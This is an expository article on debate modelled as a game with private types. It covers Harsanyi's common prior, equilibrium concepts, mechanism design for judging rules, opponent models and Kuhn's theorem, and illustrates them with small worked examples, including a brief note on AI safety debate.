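# Debate and argumentation as games with private types: strategies, utilities and truthful answers

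## A debate written as a game

In game theory, a debate is a contest in which parties with a stake in the result present arguments to a judge, who then makes a decision based on them. The parties may be lawyers, lobbyists, scientists or computer programs. The contest is a game because what each party should say depends on what the others know, want and are likely to say. Argumentation theorists in computer science study sets of arguments, some of which defeat others, and ask which ones a judge should accept. Economists study how speakers persuade a listener who knows less than they do. AI safety researchers study debates between two AI systems before a human or a weaker machine, hoping that each system will expose errors in the other's answer that the judge could not find alone.

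A trial is the standard example of why logic alone does not settle such contests. *Logical mechanism design* (Rahwan and Larson, 2011) describes a trial in which the judge wants the most informed judgment possible, the plaintiff wants to win and the defendant wants an acquittal. Each side chooses its witnesses and documents accordingly, and a lawyer with a damaging letter will withhold it if the rules allow. So whether the judge learns the truth depends partly on incentives. Formal work examines which assumptions about the debaters make truthful answers their best play, and which prevent this.

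### The parts of the model

The notation follows *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008). Each debater i has a private type θ_i, which consists of the arguments it could make, what it wants and what it believes about the others when play begins. The debaters' types are drawn from a joint probability distribution, the common prior, which every player knows. A strategy s_i specifies what debater i would do for each type it might have, at each point where it might have to act. A judging rule g turns what the debaters said into an outcome o, which may be a winner, an answer, a set of accepted arguments or the judge's final belief. Debater i's utility, u_i(o, θ_i), is a number for how much it values that outcome when its type is θ_i.

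The judge is usually just this rule, announced in advance. Some models instead make the judge a player with its own payoff. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), for instance, a speaker's private type is "expert" or "quack", and the judge has to choose between two speakers without knowing which is which.

A very small debate has all of these parts. Ann argues for a claim and Ben argues against it. Ann holds a supporting document with probability 0.6. Ben holds a rebuttal with probability 0.3, independently of what Ann holds. Each can hide a document but cannot forge one. The judge accepts the claim only if Ann shows the support and Ben shows no rebuttal. Ann wins if the judge accepts the claim, and Ben wins otherwise. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

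Ann has two possible types and so does Ben, which makes four combinations. If both show whatever they have, the results are these:

| Ann has the support | Ben has the rebuttal | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Ann |
| yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Ben |
| no | no | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Ben |
| no | yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Ben |

Ann therefore wins with probability 0.42 and Ben with probability 0.58.

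### Harsanyi's lottery

Ann does not know whether Ben holds the rebuttal, and for some time game theory had no good way to handle this kind of ignorance. John Nash's work in the early 1950s dealt with games in which each player knew the others' preferences. John Harsanyi studied games in which players lack that knowledge, and he shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten, according to a biography on the economics site Econlib.

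The obstacle was a regress in the players' beliefs about each other. Ann's choice depends on what she thinks Ben holds, and Ben's depends on what he thinks Ann holds. Ann therefore needs a view about Ben's view of her, then a view about what Ben takes her view of him to be, and so on with no natural place to stop. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress. In a Bayesian treatment, each further level is a probability distribution over the distributions one level down, and the mathematics quickly becomes unmanageable.

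Harsanyi solved this problem by starting the game with a lottery. Before anyone speaks, a chance move draws a type for every player from a joint distribution. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the distribution. Ann is like a card player who knows the deck but cannot see the other player's hand. Harsanyi called a game one of *incomplete* information if the players do not fully know the rules, including each other's payoffs. In a game of *imperfect* information, they know the rules but have not seen some earlier move. The lottery turns a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to analyse. It also removes the regress, because a player can work out a belief of any order from the one distribution. For example, Ann assigns a probability of 0.3 to a rebuttal, Ben knows that she does, and she knows that he knows.

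Harsanyi identified three basic things that a player might not know: what result follows from the players' actions, how much the players value each result, and which strategies are available to them. In a debate, these are how the judge will respond to an argument, what the opponent wants, and which arguments the opponent has. Harsanyi argued that the third needs no separate treatment, because the analysis is the same whether Ann cannot produce a document or could produce it but would get such a low payoff that she never does. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, use a version of this device. In their private-information model, a debater's type is the set of arguments available to that debater, and a debater who tries any other argument loses to an opponent who uses only available ones.

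All this holds only if each player's beliefs about the others, given its own type, are the conditional probabilities that follow from a single shared distribution, called a common prior. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery then yields an equilibrium of the original game, and conversely. A common prior is a strong assumption about two people who may never have met, and sometimes none exists because the players' beliefs are inconsistent with one another. Equilibria can still exist without one, and *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves that they do in a wide class of games if the players' beliefs meet a weaker technical condition.

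The lottery need not have taken place. In *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) distinguishes "genuine" incomplete information from a real chance move whose result the players have only partly seen. He notes that the same mathematical structure can represent both, although their interpretations differ in ways that matter. If Ann found her document in a filing cabinet instead of being dealt it, the calculation is the same as long as Ben thinks there was a 0.6 chance that she would find it.

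### What counts as best play

To predict what debaters will do, an analyst needs a criterion for the "best" strategy. For a debater i with private type θ_i and an opponent j, u_i(s_i, s_j, θ_i) denotes i's utility from the outcome of their strategies s_i and s_j.

Ann and Ben's game is zero-sum, which means that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss:

u_i(o, θ_i) + u_j(o, θ_j) = c, for every outcome o and all types.

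Textbooks usually set the constant c to 0, but here it is 1. Subtracting ½ from every payoff converts this version into the usual one without changing anyone's preferences.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own alone:

u_i(s_i, s_j, θ_i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_j, θ_i), for every alternative s_i′, and likewise for j.

In other words, Ann could not do better given what Ben is doing, and Ben could not do better given what Ann is doing. Rahwan and Larson point to two weaknesses. The definition assumes that the players know each other's preferences, and a game may have several equilibria. An example in their *Argumentation and Game Theory* (2009) has four, not counting those in which the players randomise. Alice wants to go to the ballet and Brian to a soccer match, but both would rather go to either than stay at home. Each can raise an objection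 that the other cannot answer. Alice can say that she is too sick to be outdoors, and Brian can say that his ex-wife will be at the ballet. If both raise their objections, they stay at home. In two of the four equilibria they go to the ballet, in the other two they go to the match, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions are easier to deal with, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

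A strategy is **dominant** if it does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does:

u_i(s_i, s_j, θ_i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_j, θ_i), for every alternative s_i′ *and every s_j*.

The inequality is the same as for Nash equilibrium, but the added words make it far more demanding. Ann's strategy of showing the document if she has it meets this condition. If Ben shows a rebuttal, she loses either way, and if he shows none, she wins only by showing the document, so showing it is never worse than hiding it. If Ben has the rebuttal, he is certain to win by showing it, whereas hiding it works only if Ann shows nothing. Neither of them needs an opinion about the other's type, or even about whether the other is rational, which is why Rahwan and Larson describe dominance as very robust. They add that in many games no player has a dominant strategy. Alice has none, because her best argument depends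 on Brian's.

A **Bayes-Nash equilibrium** asks for less. Each type of each debater must do best on average, given its beliefs about the types it might be facing:

E[u_i(s_i(θ_i), s_j(θ_j), θ_i) | θ_i] ≥ E[u_i(s_i′(θ_i), s_j(θ_j), θ_i) | θ_i], for every θ_i and every alternative s_i′, and likewise for j.

E is the average over the opponent's type θ_j, weighted by the common prior conditional on i's own type. Suppose Ben plans to show a rebuttal whenever he has one. If Ann has the document, she expects 0.7 from showing it and 0 from hiding it. If Ann also plans to show the document whenever she has it, Ben with the rebuttal gets 1 by showing it and expects 0.4 by hiding it, because Ann has nothing to show with probability 0.4. So "show what you have" on both sides is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, as any pair of dominant strategies must be. It is the only equilibrium because, whatever Ben plans,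 he shows no rebuttal with probability at least 0.7, so Ann with the document strictly gains by showing it. Given that she shows it, Ben strictly gains by showing his rebuttal.

According to *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), it doesn't matter in standard Bayesian games whether Ann picks her plan before the lottery, with both of her possible types in view, or afterwards, because an equilibrium strategy is also a best reply for each individual type that has positive probability.

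The choice of criterion matters in practice for AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents debate rules under which honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both AI systems. The earlier rules it aims to improve on guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply. That reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways, so an honest debater has to find the right one for each opponent. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant.

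### Designing the rule

So far the judge's rule has been fixed, and the task has been to work out how people will play under it. Mechanism design instead starts from the result that the debate ought to produce and looks for a rule under which self-interested debaters will produce it. Rahwan and Larson suggest calling this "reverse game theory". The designer writes down a function f, which gives the outcome that the designer would choose for each combination of types if those types were visible. Because they are not, the designer announces a rule g and lets the debaters play. The rule *implements* f if some equilibrium s satisfies g(s(θ)) = f(θ) for every combination of types θ.

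Suppose the designer wants the judge to accept the claim exactly when the support exists and no rebuttal does. The judge's rule in the example implements that function in dominant strategies, so it is strategy-proof. If the judge instead ignored rebuttals and accepted the claim whenever Ann showed her document, she would win with probability 0.6. If the judge presumed the claim true and rejected it only on seeing a rebuttal, she would win with probability 0.7, and her document would not affect the outcome. Neither debater has any reason to hide a document under either of these alternative rules, so the designer cannot choose a rule based on the debaters' openness alone.

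The main labour-saving result in this field is the revelation principle. If any rule implements a function f in dominant strategies, then f is also implemented by a direct rule, under which each debater reports its type and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. This holds because the designer can build each debater's original strategy into the new rule, so that a truthful report leads to the same outcome as before and a debater gains nothing from a false one.

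Designers can therefore search only among truthful direct rules. Rahwan and Larson caution that this does not mean direct rules should be used in practice, since they put a heavy computational burden on whoever runs them and require people to disclose what they may want to keep private. A more serious limit for debates is that the principle can fail when the true state of the world restricts what a debater can say, as Heckett and Conitzer note. Documents that nobody can forge are one such restriction.

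### What the debaters will do, and whether the decision is true

The figure of 0.42 is a prediction of how often Ann wins if both debaters play their best strategies, not the probability that the claim is true. Nothing in the example connects the documents to the truth of the claim. In 28 of every hundred debates, neither side has anything to show, and the judge rejects the claim. If the claim is true in half of these, the judge is wrong in 14 of every hundred debates for this reason alone, although both debaters have hidden nothing and neither could have played better.

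Some research answers only the question of how debaters will behave. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes two earlier papers in which debaters play the same game repeatedly and adjust as they go. Both papers show that the debaters' average play converges to an equilibrium, but they assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

An equilibrium in a debate game can leave the judge no better informed. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyzes a zero-sum debate in which messages do not directly affect payoffs. This game has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the transcript adds nothing to what the judge already knew about the right answer. The judge can do no better than ignore the debate, and makes as many mistakes as without one. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* describes a game with an equilibrium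 in which the expert reports the truth and the judge does as well as any longer or more sophisticated debate between the two speakers would allow. Since both games have an equilibrium, a judge cannot infer from a proof that play will reach one whether the answer can be trusted.

Heckett and Conitzer first work out how the debaters will play under a given rule, then compute the rule's *error*, which in their main cases is the probability that the wrong side wins. They have to specify beforehand which side is wrong in each state of the world. In their running example, two economists argue before a politician about whether minimum wages raise productivity, and the one with more historical examples to draw on ought to win. A rule with zero error would always pick that economist. No judging rule can settle whether having more examples shows how a minimum wage affects productivity, which is a question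 for economics.

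## Types: what each debater privately knows and believes

A debater's type consists of its evidence, its preferences and its beliefs about the other debater, but models of debate usually concentrate on evidence. For argumentation, Rahwan and Larson narrow the type to the set of arguments an agent can put forward, much as Heckett and Conitzer do. However, debaters' beliefs can also determine whether any judging rule will reliably pick the right side.

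### Evidence and preferences

In Rahwan and Larson's model, each agent announces a set of arguments and can misreport by inventing some or hiding some. They rule out invention by assuming an outside verifier, who checks whether an agent could make a given argument and expels anyone caught making one up. They compare this to a court that discredits all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. Hiding is much harder to detect, because a witness may withhold evidence against the defendant that would also damage the witness's own character, without anyone else finding out. A debater can therefore pass for a type with fewer arguments than it has, but not for one with more.

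Heckett and Conitzer's debaters each play a single action, which may be a bundle of evidence. In their example, two economists argue about minimum wages, and a politician asks each for four historical cases, so an action is a choice of four cases. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from seeing them do it. But the better-supported economist can choose among 35,960 sets of four, and the other among only 70. With four times the evidence, the first economist has more than 500 times as many possible actions, and Heckett and Conitzer's judging rules use this difference.

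Rahwan and Larson assume that the players know which arguments defeat which. Ann may be unsure whether Ben holds a rebuttal, but she knows that it would defeat her document if he did. In *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, Grossi and van der Hoek instead make both players uncertain about the attack graph, which records which arguments attack which. They study a game in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent's objections. When both players know the graph, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the argument belongs to the *grounded extension*. This set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds, step by step, the arguments it defends. When the players are uncertain about the graph, a proponent who holds a good reply but does not realise that it answers the objection may lose the argument even if it belongs to the grounded extension.

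Preferences belong in the type because two debaters with the same documents may want different things. One advocate may care only about winning, while another also dislikes being caught making a weak argument. In Rahwan and Larson's main model, each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, so its preferences follow from those arguments and the type doesn't need to list them separately.

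### Beliefs and correlated types

The rest of a type is a conditional probability distribution, p(θ_j | θ_i), which gives the probability that debater i, when of type θ_i, assigns to each possible type θ_j of the opponent j. In the earlier version of Ann and Ben's debate, the two holdings were independent, so each debater's beliefs about the other did not depend on their own type.

Now suppose that both papers would come from the same archive, so that Ben is more likely to have found something if Ann has. The overall chances remain 0.6 for her document and 0.3 for his rebuttal, but the joint probabilities change:

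| | Ben has the rebuttal | Ben has no rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has the support | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Ann has no support | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Ann's belief about whether Ben holds the rebuttal now depends on her own evidence. If she has the document, she gives him a 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 chance of holding the rebuttal. If she has nothing, she gives him a 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 chance. Showing whatever they have is still a dominant strategy for both debaters, but Ann now wins 36 of every 100 debates instead of 42.

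Heckett and Conitzer show that correlation can matter far more than this, using a debate built on rock-paper-scissors. One of two debaters deserves to win, meaning that the judge would choose that debater if the judge knew the facts. Each debater is equally likely to be the deserving one. The debaters know which of them it is, but the judge does not. The judge announces in advance who wins for every pair of plays, and each debater then plays one of its available moves or does nothing.

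In one version of the game, each side has a single move, and the deserving side's move always beats its opponent's. The deserving side is equally likely to have paper against rock, scissors against paper, or rock against scissors. The judge applies the ordinary rules and treats doing nothing as losing to any move. The deserving debater plays its only move and wins every time, so the error is zero. Each debater could also work out what the other holds. A deserving debater with paper knows that its opponent has rock, while an undeserving debater with paper knows that its opponent has scissors. It matters that Heckett and Conitzer let the debaters know their roles, because the same evidence supports different beliefs in each role.

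In the other version, the deserving debater has all three moves and its opponent still has one. The extra moves hurt the deserving debater because it holds the same three in every case, so it can no longer infer its opponent's move. They would do no harm if it could see that move, because it would pick the one that wins. Since it can't, it assigns a probability of one third to each of rock, paper and scissors as its opponent's move. Under the ordinary rules, with ties settled by a coin toss, any move it plays then wins half the time, so the result is no more accurate than deciding the whole debate by a coin toss.

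A cleverer rule can improve on this, but no rule is perfect. To avoid all error, a rule would have to give each debater a move that beats everything the other could play, for the cases in which that debater deserves to win. This is impossible because those two moves would have to beat each other.

Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error is at least 1/6. Take any judging rule and imagine that both debaters had all three moves. This imaginary game is zero-sum, so there is some number v such that debater 1 can secure a winning probability of v and debater 2 can secure 1 − v. An undeserving debater 1 in the real game can borrow its strategy from the imaginary one. It draws a move as that strategy prescribes, plays the move if it holds it, and otherwise does nothing. It will hold the move it draws a third of the time, and its opponent cannot tell when, so it wins with probability at least v/3.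 By the same method, an undeserving debater 2 wins with probability at least (1 − v)/3. Each debater is the undeserving one half the time, so the error is at least

½ × v/3 + ½ × (1 − v)/3 = 1/6.

A crude rule that achieves this figure is that debater 1 wins if it plays rock and debater 2 wins otherwise. When debater 1 deserves to win, it has rock and always wins. When debater 2 deserves to win, it loses only if debater 1's single move is rock, which has probability 1/3. Debater 2 deserves to win half the time, so the overall error is 1/6. The best possible error therefore rises from zero to 1/6, although the deserving side has gained two moves and its opponent has gained none.

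### Private from the opponent, or only from the judge

The harm in this example comes from what the deserving debater cannot see. Heckett and Conitzer therefore distinguish *common knowledge* debates, in which the debaters know each other's available actions but the judge does not, from *private information* debates, in which each debater knows only its own. They think the common knowledge version suits the two economists, who are experts on the same historical record. Some models of AI debate go further and let both debaters see all the relevant facts. Lawyers before a trial often fit the private information version.

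The analysis is simpler when only the judge lacks information. Each state of the world then gives the debaters a separate zero-sum game, which they can solve without any beliefs about types. Giving a debater more actions never leaves it worse off under a fixed rule. If the debaters don't know each other's evidence, each must use the same strategy in all the states it cannot tell apart, and the guarantee about the judge's error fails, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

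Private information also makes the error harder to define. The value of the debaters' game determines how often each side wins on average, but the wrong decisions may fall in trivial cases in one equilibrium and in serious cases in another. The debaters have no reason to prefer either equilibrium, but the judge may care a great deal. Heckett and Conitzer therefore define the error of a private information debate only for games in which every wrong decision is equally bad for the judge.

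If each debater's own evidence identifies the state of the world, a private information debate works exactly like a common knowledge one, because neither debater knows anything the other doesn't. This is true of the single-move version of rock-paper-scissors. A judge may therefore gain by making the debaters exchange evidence before they argue, as courts do in pre-trial discovery. In the three-move version, an exchange would bring the lowest possible error back to zero. The judge would have to compel it, because the undeserving side can win only if it keeps its move secret.

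### Beliefs about beliefs

A debater may also need to know what its opponent believes about it. Suppose Ann has two documents, X and Y, and time to present only one. Ben has a rebuttal to each, but he can present only one and must choose it before he hears her. Ann wrongly believes that Ben can rebut only X, so she will present Y. If Ben knows this, he prepares the rebuttal to Y and wins. If he instead thinks she believes he can rebut only Y, he prepares the rebuttal to X and loses. Ben has the same evidence and the same correct belief about Ann's documents in both cases, so the result depends on what he thinks she believes about him.

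Game theorists call the full list of such beliefs a belief hierarchy. The first level is what Ann thinks about the facts, including Ben's evidence. The second is what she thinks about the facts and Ben's first-level beliefs together, and so on without end. Harsanyi's lottery removes this regress, since a type and a probability table determine every level.

In the archive example, every level of belief can be calculated from the same four joint probabilities. If Ann has her document, her first-level belief is that Ben has the rebuttal with probability 0.4. If Ben has it, he gives her document a probability of 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. If he does not, he gives it 0.36/0.7, or about 0.51. Her second-level belief is therefore a 0.4 chance that Ben's estimate is 0.8 and a 0.6 chance that it is about 0.51. For the third level, she works out what each of Ben's two types believes about her first-level belief.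 If Ben has the rebuttal, he believes there is a 0.8 chance that her estimate is 0.4 and a 0.2 chance that it is 0.15.

This shows that types generate hierarchies, but some hierarchies might still have no type that represents them, in which case Harsanyi's method would exclude some states of mind. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other players' hierarchies. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree with one another, so that, for instance, Ann's second-level belief implies the same chance of a rebuttal as her first-level one. A coherent hierarchy can therefore serve as a type, and the set of all coherent hierarchies is a type space large enough to contain the others.

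Their construction does not need a common prior. Ann's and Ben's hierarchies may each be coherent even when no single table could have produced both. Using a small table like the one above therefore requires strong assumptions about the debaters' minds, namely that each has one of only two possible states of belief, that both know this, and that each knows the other knows it.

### Opponent models

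Computer scientists who write programs that argue have mostly used an *opponent model* instead of a common prior. An opponent model is one debater's private estimate of what the other knows and wants. *Arguing Using Opponent Models* (Oren and Norman, 2010) represents both the opponent's arguments and its goals, and allows the model to include the opponent's own model of the program. The program chooses an argument much as a chess program chooses a move. For each argument it could make, it simulates the reply that the modelled opponent would choose and its own best answer to that reply, then picks the argument with the best result. Standard chess programs are built on the assumption that both players see the same board and have opposite goals, but an opponent model requires neither.

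*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) compares three versions of this idea. The simplest uses one definite model of the opponent, including what the opponent believes about the program. The second assigns probabilities to different possible models, which brings it close to the beliefs in a Harsanyi type. The third adds *virtual arguments*, which the program does not know but assumes exist and interact with the arguments it does know. Rienstra and colleagues implemented all three and found in experiments that the added detail improved a program's performance in dialogues.

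Virtual arguments can change a decision. Suppose Ann can open with X or Y, and she thinks Ben has a known rebuttal to X with probability 0.5 and to Y with probability 0.2, so she should open with Y. But if Y concerns a subject she knows little about, she might add a 0.4 chance that Ben has a rebuttal to it that she has never heard of. If the two risks are independent, Y survives with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which makes X, at 0.5, the slightly better choice. A common prior over types doesn't naturally represent this kind of caution, because it requires that every player can list all the arguments anyone might have.

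Dropping the common prior has other advantages. A program can build its model from records of past dialogues, for example by counting how often people who use one argument go on to use another. It can stop at two or three levels of belief about belief. It can also allow for opponents who argue suboptimally, as people often do.

The drawback is that the guarantees of equilibrium no longer hold. The program's plan is the best reply to its model of the opponent, but it may be a poor reply to the real opponent if the model is wrong. Two programs' models may also be inconsistent with each other. Before the documents are handed out, Ann might expect to win 70 debates in a hundred while Ben expects to win 60. In a zero-sum game with a common prior, those two figures would have to add up to a hundred. Someone choosing a judging rule cannot use either figure to work out how often the rule will err.

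Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and options for updating an opponent model in persuasion dialogues*, observed that the field lacked a clear formal account of why an opponent model should help or how a program should maintain one. They identified conditions under which using and updating a model is beneficial in a simple form of persuasion dialogue. An equilibrium analysis avoids this problem only because it assumes that the debaters' beliefs about each other's strategies are correct.

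### Where a common prior could come from

A common prior over arguments is harder to justify than one over cards, because arguments aren't dealt from a known deck. Heckett and Conitzer's politician has to construct a prior. The politician recognises 200 historical periods and believes that 40 of them contain minimum wage increases, of which 32 support one side and 8 the other. The politician thinks either side is equally likely to have the 32, and that every assignment of the cases to the periods is equally likely. These are one person's beliefs, but the model assumes that the economists know and share them.

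The task is much harder in larger debates. With 20 possible arguments, each debater has 2²⁰ possible sets of them, or just over a million, and a joint distribution for two debaters covers about 1.1 trillion pairs. No record of past debates could supply that many separate probabilities, so a modeller has to assume something simpler, such as independence or equal likelihood. The rock-paper-scissors example shows how much can depend on that choice. Requiring the list of possible arguments in advance is also odd, because people often hold debates to hear arguments they have not thought of.

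Defenders of the common prior reply that differences in belief need an explanation, and that the natural one is a difference in information. Robert Aumann, the best known of them, called this view the Harsanyi doctrine. If Ann thinks a rebuttal unlikely and Ben's friends think it likely, they have presumably seen or heard different things. On this view, the modeller should include those experiences in their types and start from a point before either had learned anything, because rational people with the same information would have the same beliefs. A common prior also limits the theorist, who could otherwise explain almost any behaviour by assuming the players hold suitably odd opinions about each other.

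The reply gives modellers a good reason to look for the cause of a disagreement before treating it as basic, but it is less convincing as a claim about debaters. The usual axioms of rational choice require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, and do not determine what those probabilities should be at the start. Real people also never had beliefs without any experience behind them, so the point at which neither side had learned anything is imaginary. Aumann himself proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that their estimates must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge between them. Yet honest people who know each other's opinions often go on disagreeing, which suggests that they have different priors or do not reason as the model requires.

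This makes no difference to how Ann and Ben should play the original debate, because each has a dominant strategy. The judge needs a distribution to estimate how often each will win, but can use their own, which the debaters need not share or even know. But when Ann must choose between X and Y, nobody can predict the winner without specifying what each debater believes about the other's beliefs.

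## Strategies: a plan for every type and every turn

A debater's strategy determines which of the things its type allows it to say it actually says. When a debate has several turns, debater i's strategy is a function s_i(θ_i, h) that gives a move for each type θ_i and each history h, where h is what the debater has observed of the debate so far. Rahwan and Larson call this a complete contingency plan.

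Ann's strategy must include what she would do without her document, even when she is holding it, because Ben cannot see which type of Ann he faces and his best reply depends on what both types would do. In the original debate, where both speak at once, Ben expected 0.4 from hiding his rebuttal, assuming that Ann would show her document if she had it. If she planned to hide the document, Ben could hide his rebuttal and be certain to win.

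### Moves, plans and strategies

Papers often use "strategy" for three different things. A move is what a debater says at one turn. A plan for one type tells a debater with particular evidence what to do at every turn. A full strategy contains a plan for every type. Rahwan and Larson define the full strategy but often leave the type, θ_i, out of the notation. In their main model, where debaters reveal their arguments all at once, a "strategy" is the set of arguments a debater reveals.

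This shorthand does little harm when everyone knows which type is meant, but a debater can have far more strategies than moves. Suppose there are three possible arguments, and a debater may hold any subset of them and can hide arguments but not invent them. There are then eight possible types. A debater that holds all three arguments has eight possible moves, one for each subset it could reveal. But a full strategy specifies what to reveal for each of the eight types, so there are 4,096 possible strategies. With four arguments, there are about 4.3 billion.

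### When Ann speaks first

Now suppose Ben hears Ann before he replies. Ann has two plans, because she can show the document or pass if she has it and can only pass if she does not. Ben has a choice only if he holds the rebuttal, but he then has one choice after Ann shows her document and another after she passes. This gives him four plans. With the original probabilities, Ann's chances of winning are:

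| Ben's plan if he has the rebuttal | Ann shows the document if she has it | Ann always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Show it whatever Ann does | 0.42 | 0 |
| Show it only if Ann shows | 0.42 | 0 |
| Show it only if Ann passes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Never show it | 0.60 | 0 |

The first two plans are Ben's best. They differ only in what he does after Ann has passed, when he has already won. The debate therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, whereas the simultaneous version had one. Ann wins 42% of the time in both equilibria.

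The number of strategies grows quickly. If each debater has two types and always has three possible moves, the first speaker chooses a move for each type and so has 3² = 9 strategies. The responder chooses a move for each combination of its own type and the opening it might hear, which gives six situations and 3⁶ = 729 strategies. If the first speaker then gets a second turn, it has 20 situations to plan for across both turns and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, strategies.

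Many of those 20 situations can never arise, because the speaker's own opening rules them out. Omitting them would reduce the 3.5 billion strategies to 6,561. But Leyton-Brown and Wright point out in *Game Theoretic Analysis* that, under the standard definition, a strategy assigns an action to every point of choice, even those that play will never reach. A debater's reasons for choosing one opening can depend on what it would have done after another.

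### Debates in which nothing is hidden

For example, Rahwan and Larson turn Alice and Brian's argument about the ballet and the soccer match into a game in which the two alternate turns, starting with Alice. Each player may make at most one argument per turn and nobody may repeat an argument. Anyone who stays silent once must stay silent afterwards. Each gets 2 for their favourite outing, 1 for the other's and 0 for staying at home.

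If Alice opens by proposing the ballet, Brian will object that his ex-wife will be there. Alice could answer that she is too sick to be outdoors, but then they would both stay at home, so she would do better to say nothing and let Brian propose the match, which gives her 1. If she opens by saying nothing, Brian proposes the match and she again gets 1. But if she opens by saying she is too sick, Brian's objection to the ballet would keep them both at home, so he doesn't raise it. Alice then proposes the ballet and gets 2.

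Alice therefore opens with her objection to an outing that nobody has yet proposed. Her choice depends on how Brian would have answered a different opening, and his answer depends on what she would have said next. Neither reply is made, but both are needed to explain why her opening is the best one. If Brian had gone first, he would have opened with his own objection, and they would have gone to the match.

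Backward induction finds the best move at each of the last turns, then uses those results to work back to the opening. It requires each player to know the other's preferences and arguments and to see every move. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2005), in *Extensive-Form Argumentation Games*, brought it to argumentation theory by translating abstract networks of arguments into games of this kind. Riveret, Prakken and colleagues, in *Heuristics in Argumentation*, also treat dialogues as games in which the players can see everything, and find the best strategies from the players' preferences over outcomes.

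Backward induction also rules out some Nash equilibria. Suppose Brian plans to object to the ballet whatever Alice says, and to propose the match if he still can. Alice's best reply is to let him have the match, because claiming to be sick would keep them at home. Brian then gets 2 and has no reason to change his plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it relies on a threat that Brian would not carry out, because if Alice did say she was sick, he would rather go to the ballet than object and stay at home.

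### When types are private

If one debater has a private type, the other often cannot tell which position the game has reached. When Ann passes, Ben does not know whether she has no document or is holding one back. Game theorists group positions that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*, and a strategy must prescribe the same move at every position in the set.

Under the original rule this makes no difference to Ben, who wins in either case once Ann has passed. But suppose the judge adds a challenge, which lets Ben demand the document after Ann passes. If he does, Ann wins if she has it and Ben wins otherwise. If he doesn't, the judge tosses a coin to decide the winner. If Ann shows the document at the start, the old rule still applies, so she wins with probability 0.7.

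Backward induction should begin with Ben's decision whether to challenge, but that decision now depends on Ann's strategy. If she always shows the document when she has it, a pass means she has nothing, and Ben should challenge. If she always holds it back, she still has it with probability 0.6 after a pass, and Ben does better with the coin toss. Ann's best choice also depends on Ben's, because with the document she should pass if he always challenges and show it if he never does. So there is no equilibrium in which each always makes the same choice.

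There is an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If Ann has the document, she passes two-thirds of the time. After a pass, she is equally likely to have it or not, so Ben does equally well whether or not he challenges. He challenges 40% of the time, so passing with the document gives Ann 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as showing it.

The new rule raises Ann's overall chance of winning from 0.42 to 0.54, because she sometimes wins the coin toss with nothing to show. It also reduces how often the judge sees her document, from 60 debates in 100 to 36. Showing the document was a dominant strategy under the old rule, but the challenge gives her a reason to hide it.

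Many real-life arguments have this structure. *Strategic Argumentation*, by Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, studies competitive dialogues in which two players take turns and see each other's moves but do not know which arguments the other still has.

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A **pure strategy** specifies one move in each situation. A debater using a **mixed strategy** picks one of its pure strategies at random before play begins and follows it throughout. A debater using a **behaviour strategy** makes a separate random choice each time it speaks, with probabilities that may depend on its type and on what it has heard.

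Suppose Ann must testify twice and can tell either of two stories, but will convince the judge only if she tells the same one both times. To keep Ben guessing, she can use a mixed strategy, tossing a coin beforehand and sticking with the story it selects. She could get the same effect with a behaviour strategy by tossing the coin when she first speaks and repeating herself the second time. But she has to remember what she said, because if she forgets and tosses the coin again, she will contradict herself half the time.

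Harold Kuhn proved the general result in 1953. A player has *perfect recall* if it never forgets what it once knew or did. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state Kuhn's theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning one that reaches each point in the game with the same probability. Debaters who remember everything therefore lose nothing by randomising at each turn.

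The theorem makes analysis much easier. For the responder with 729 pure strategies, a mixed strategy needs 728 separate probabilities, because the last follows from the others. A behaviour strategy needs only 12, two for each of the six situations. Sakos (2025) notes in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* that the theorem also has consequences for whether equilibria exist. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so every finite game with perfect recall also has one in behaviour strategies.

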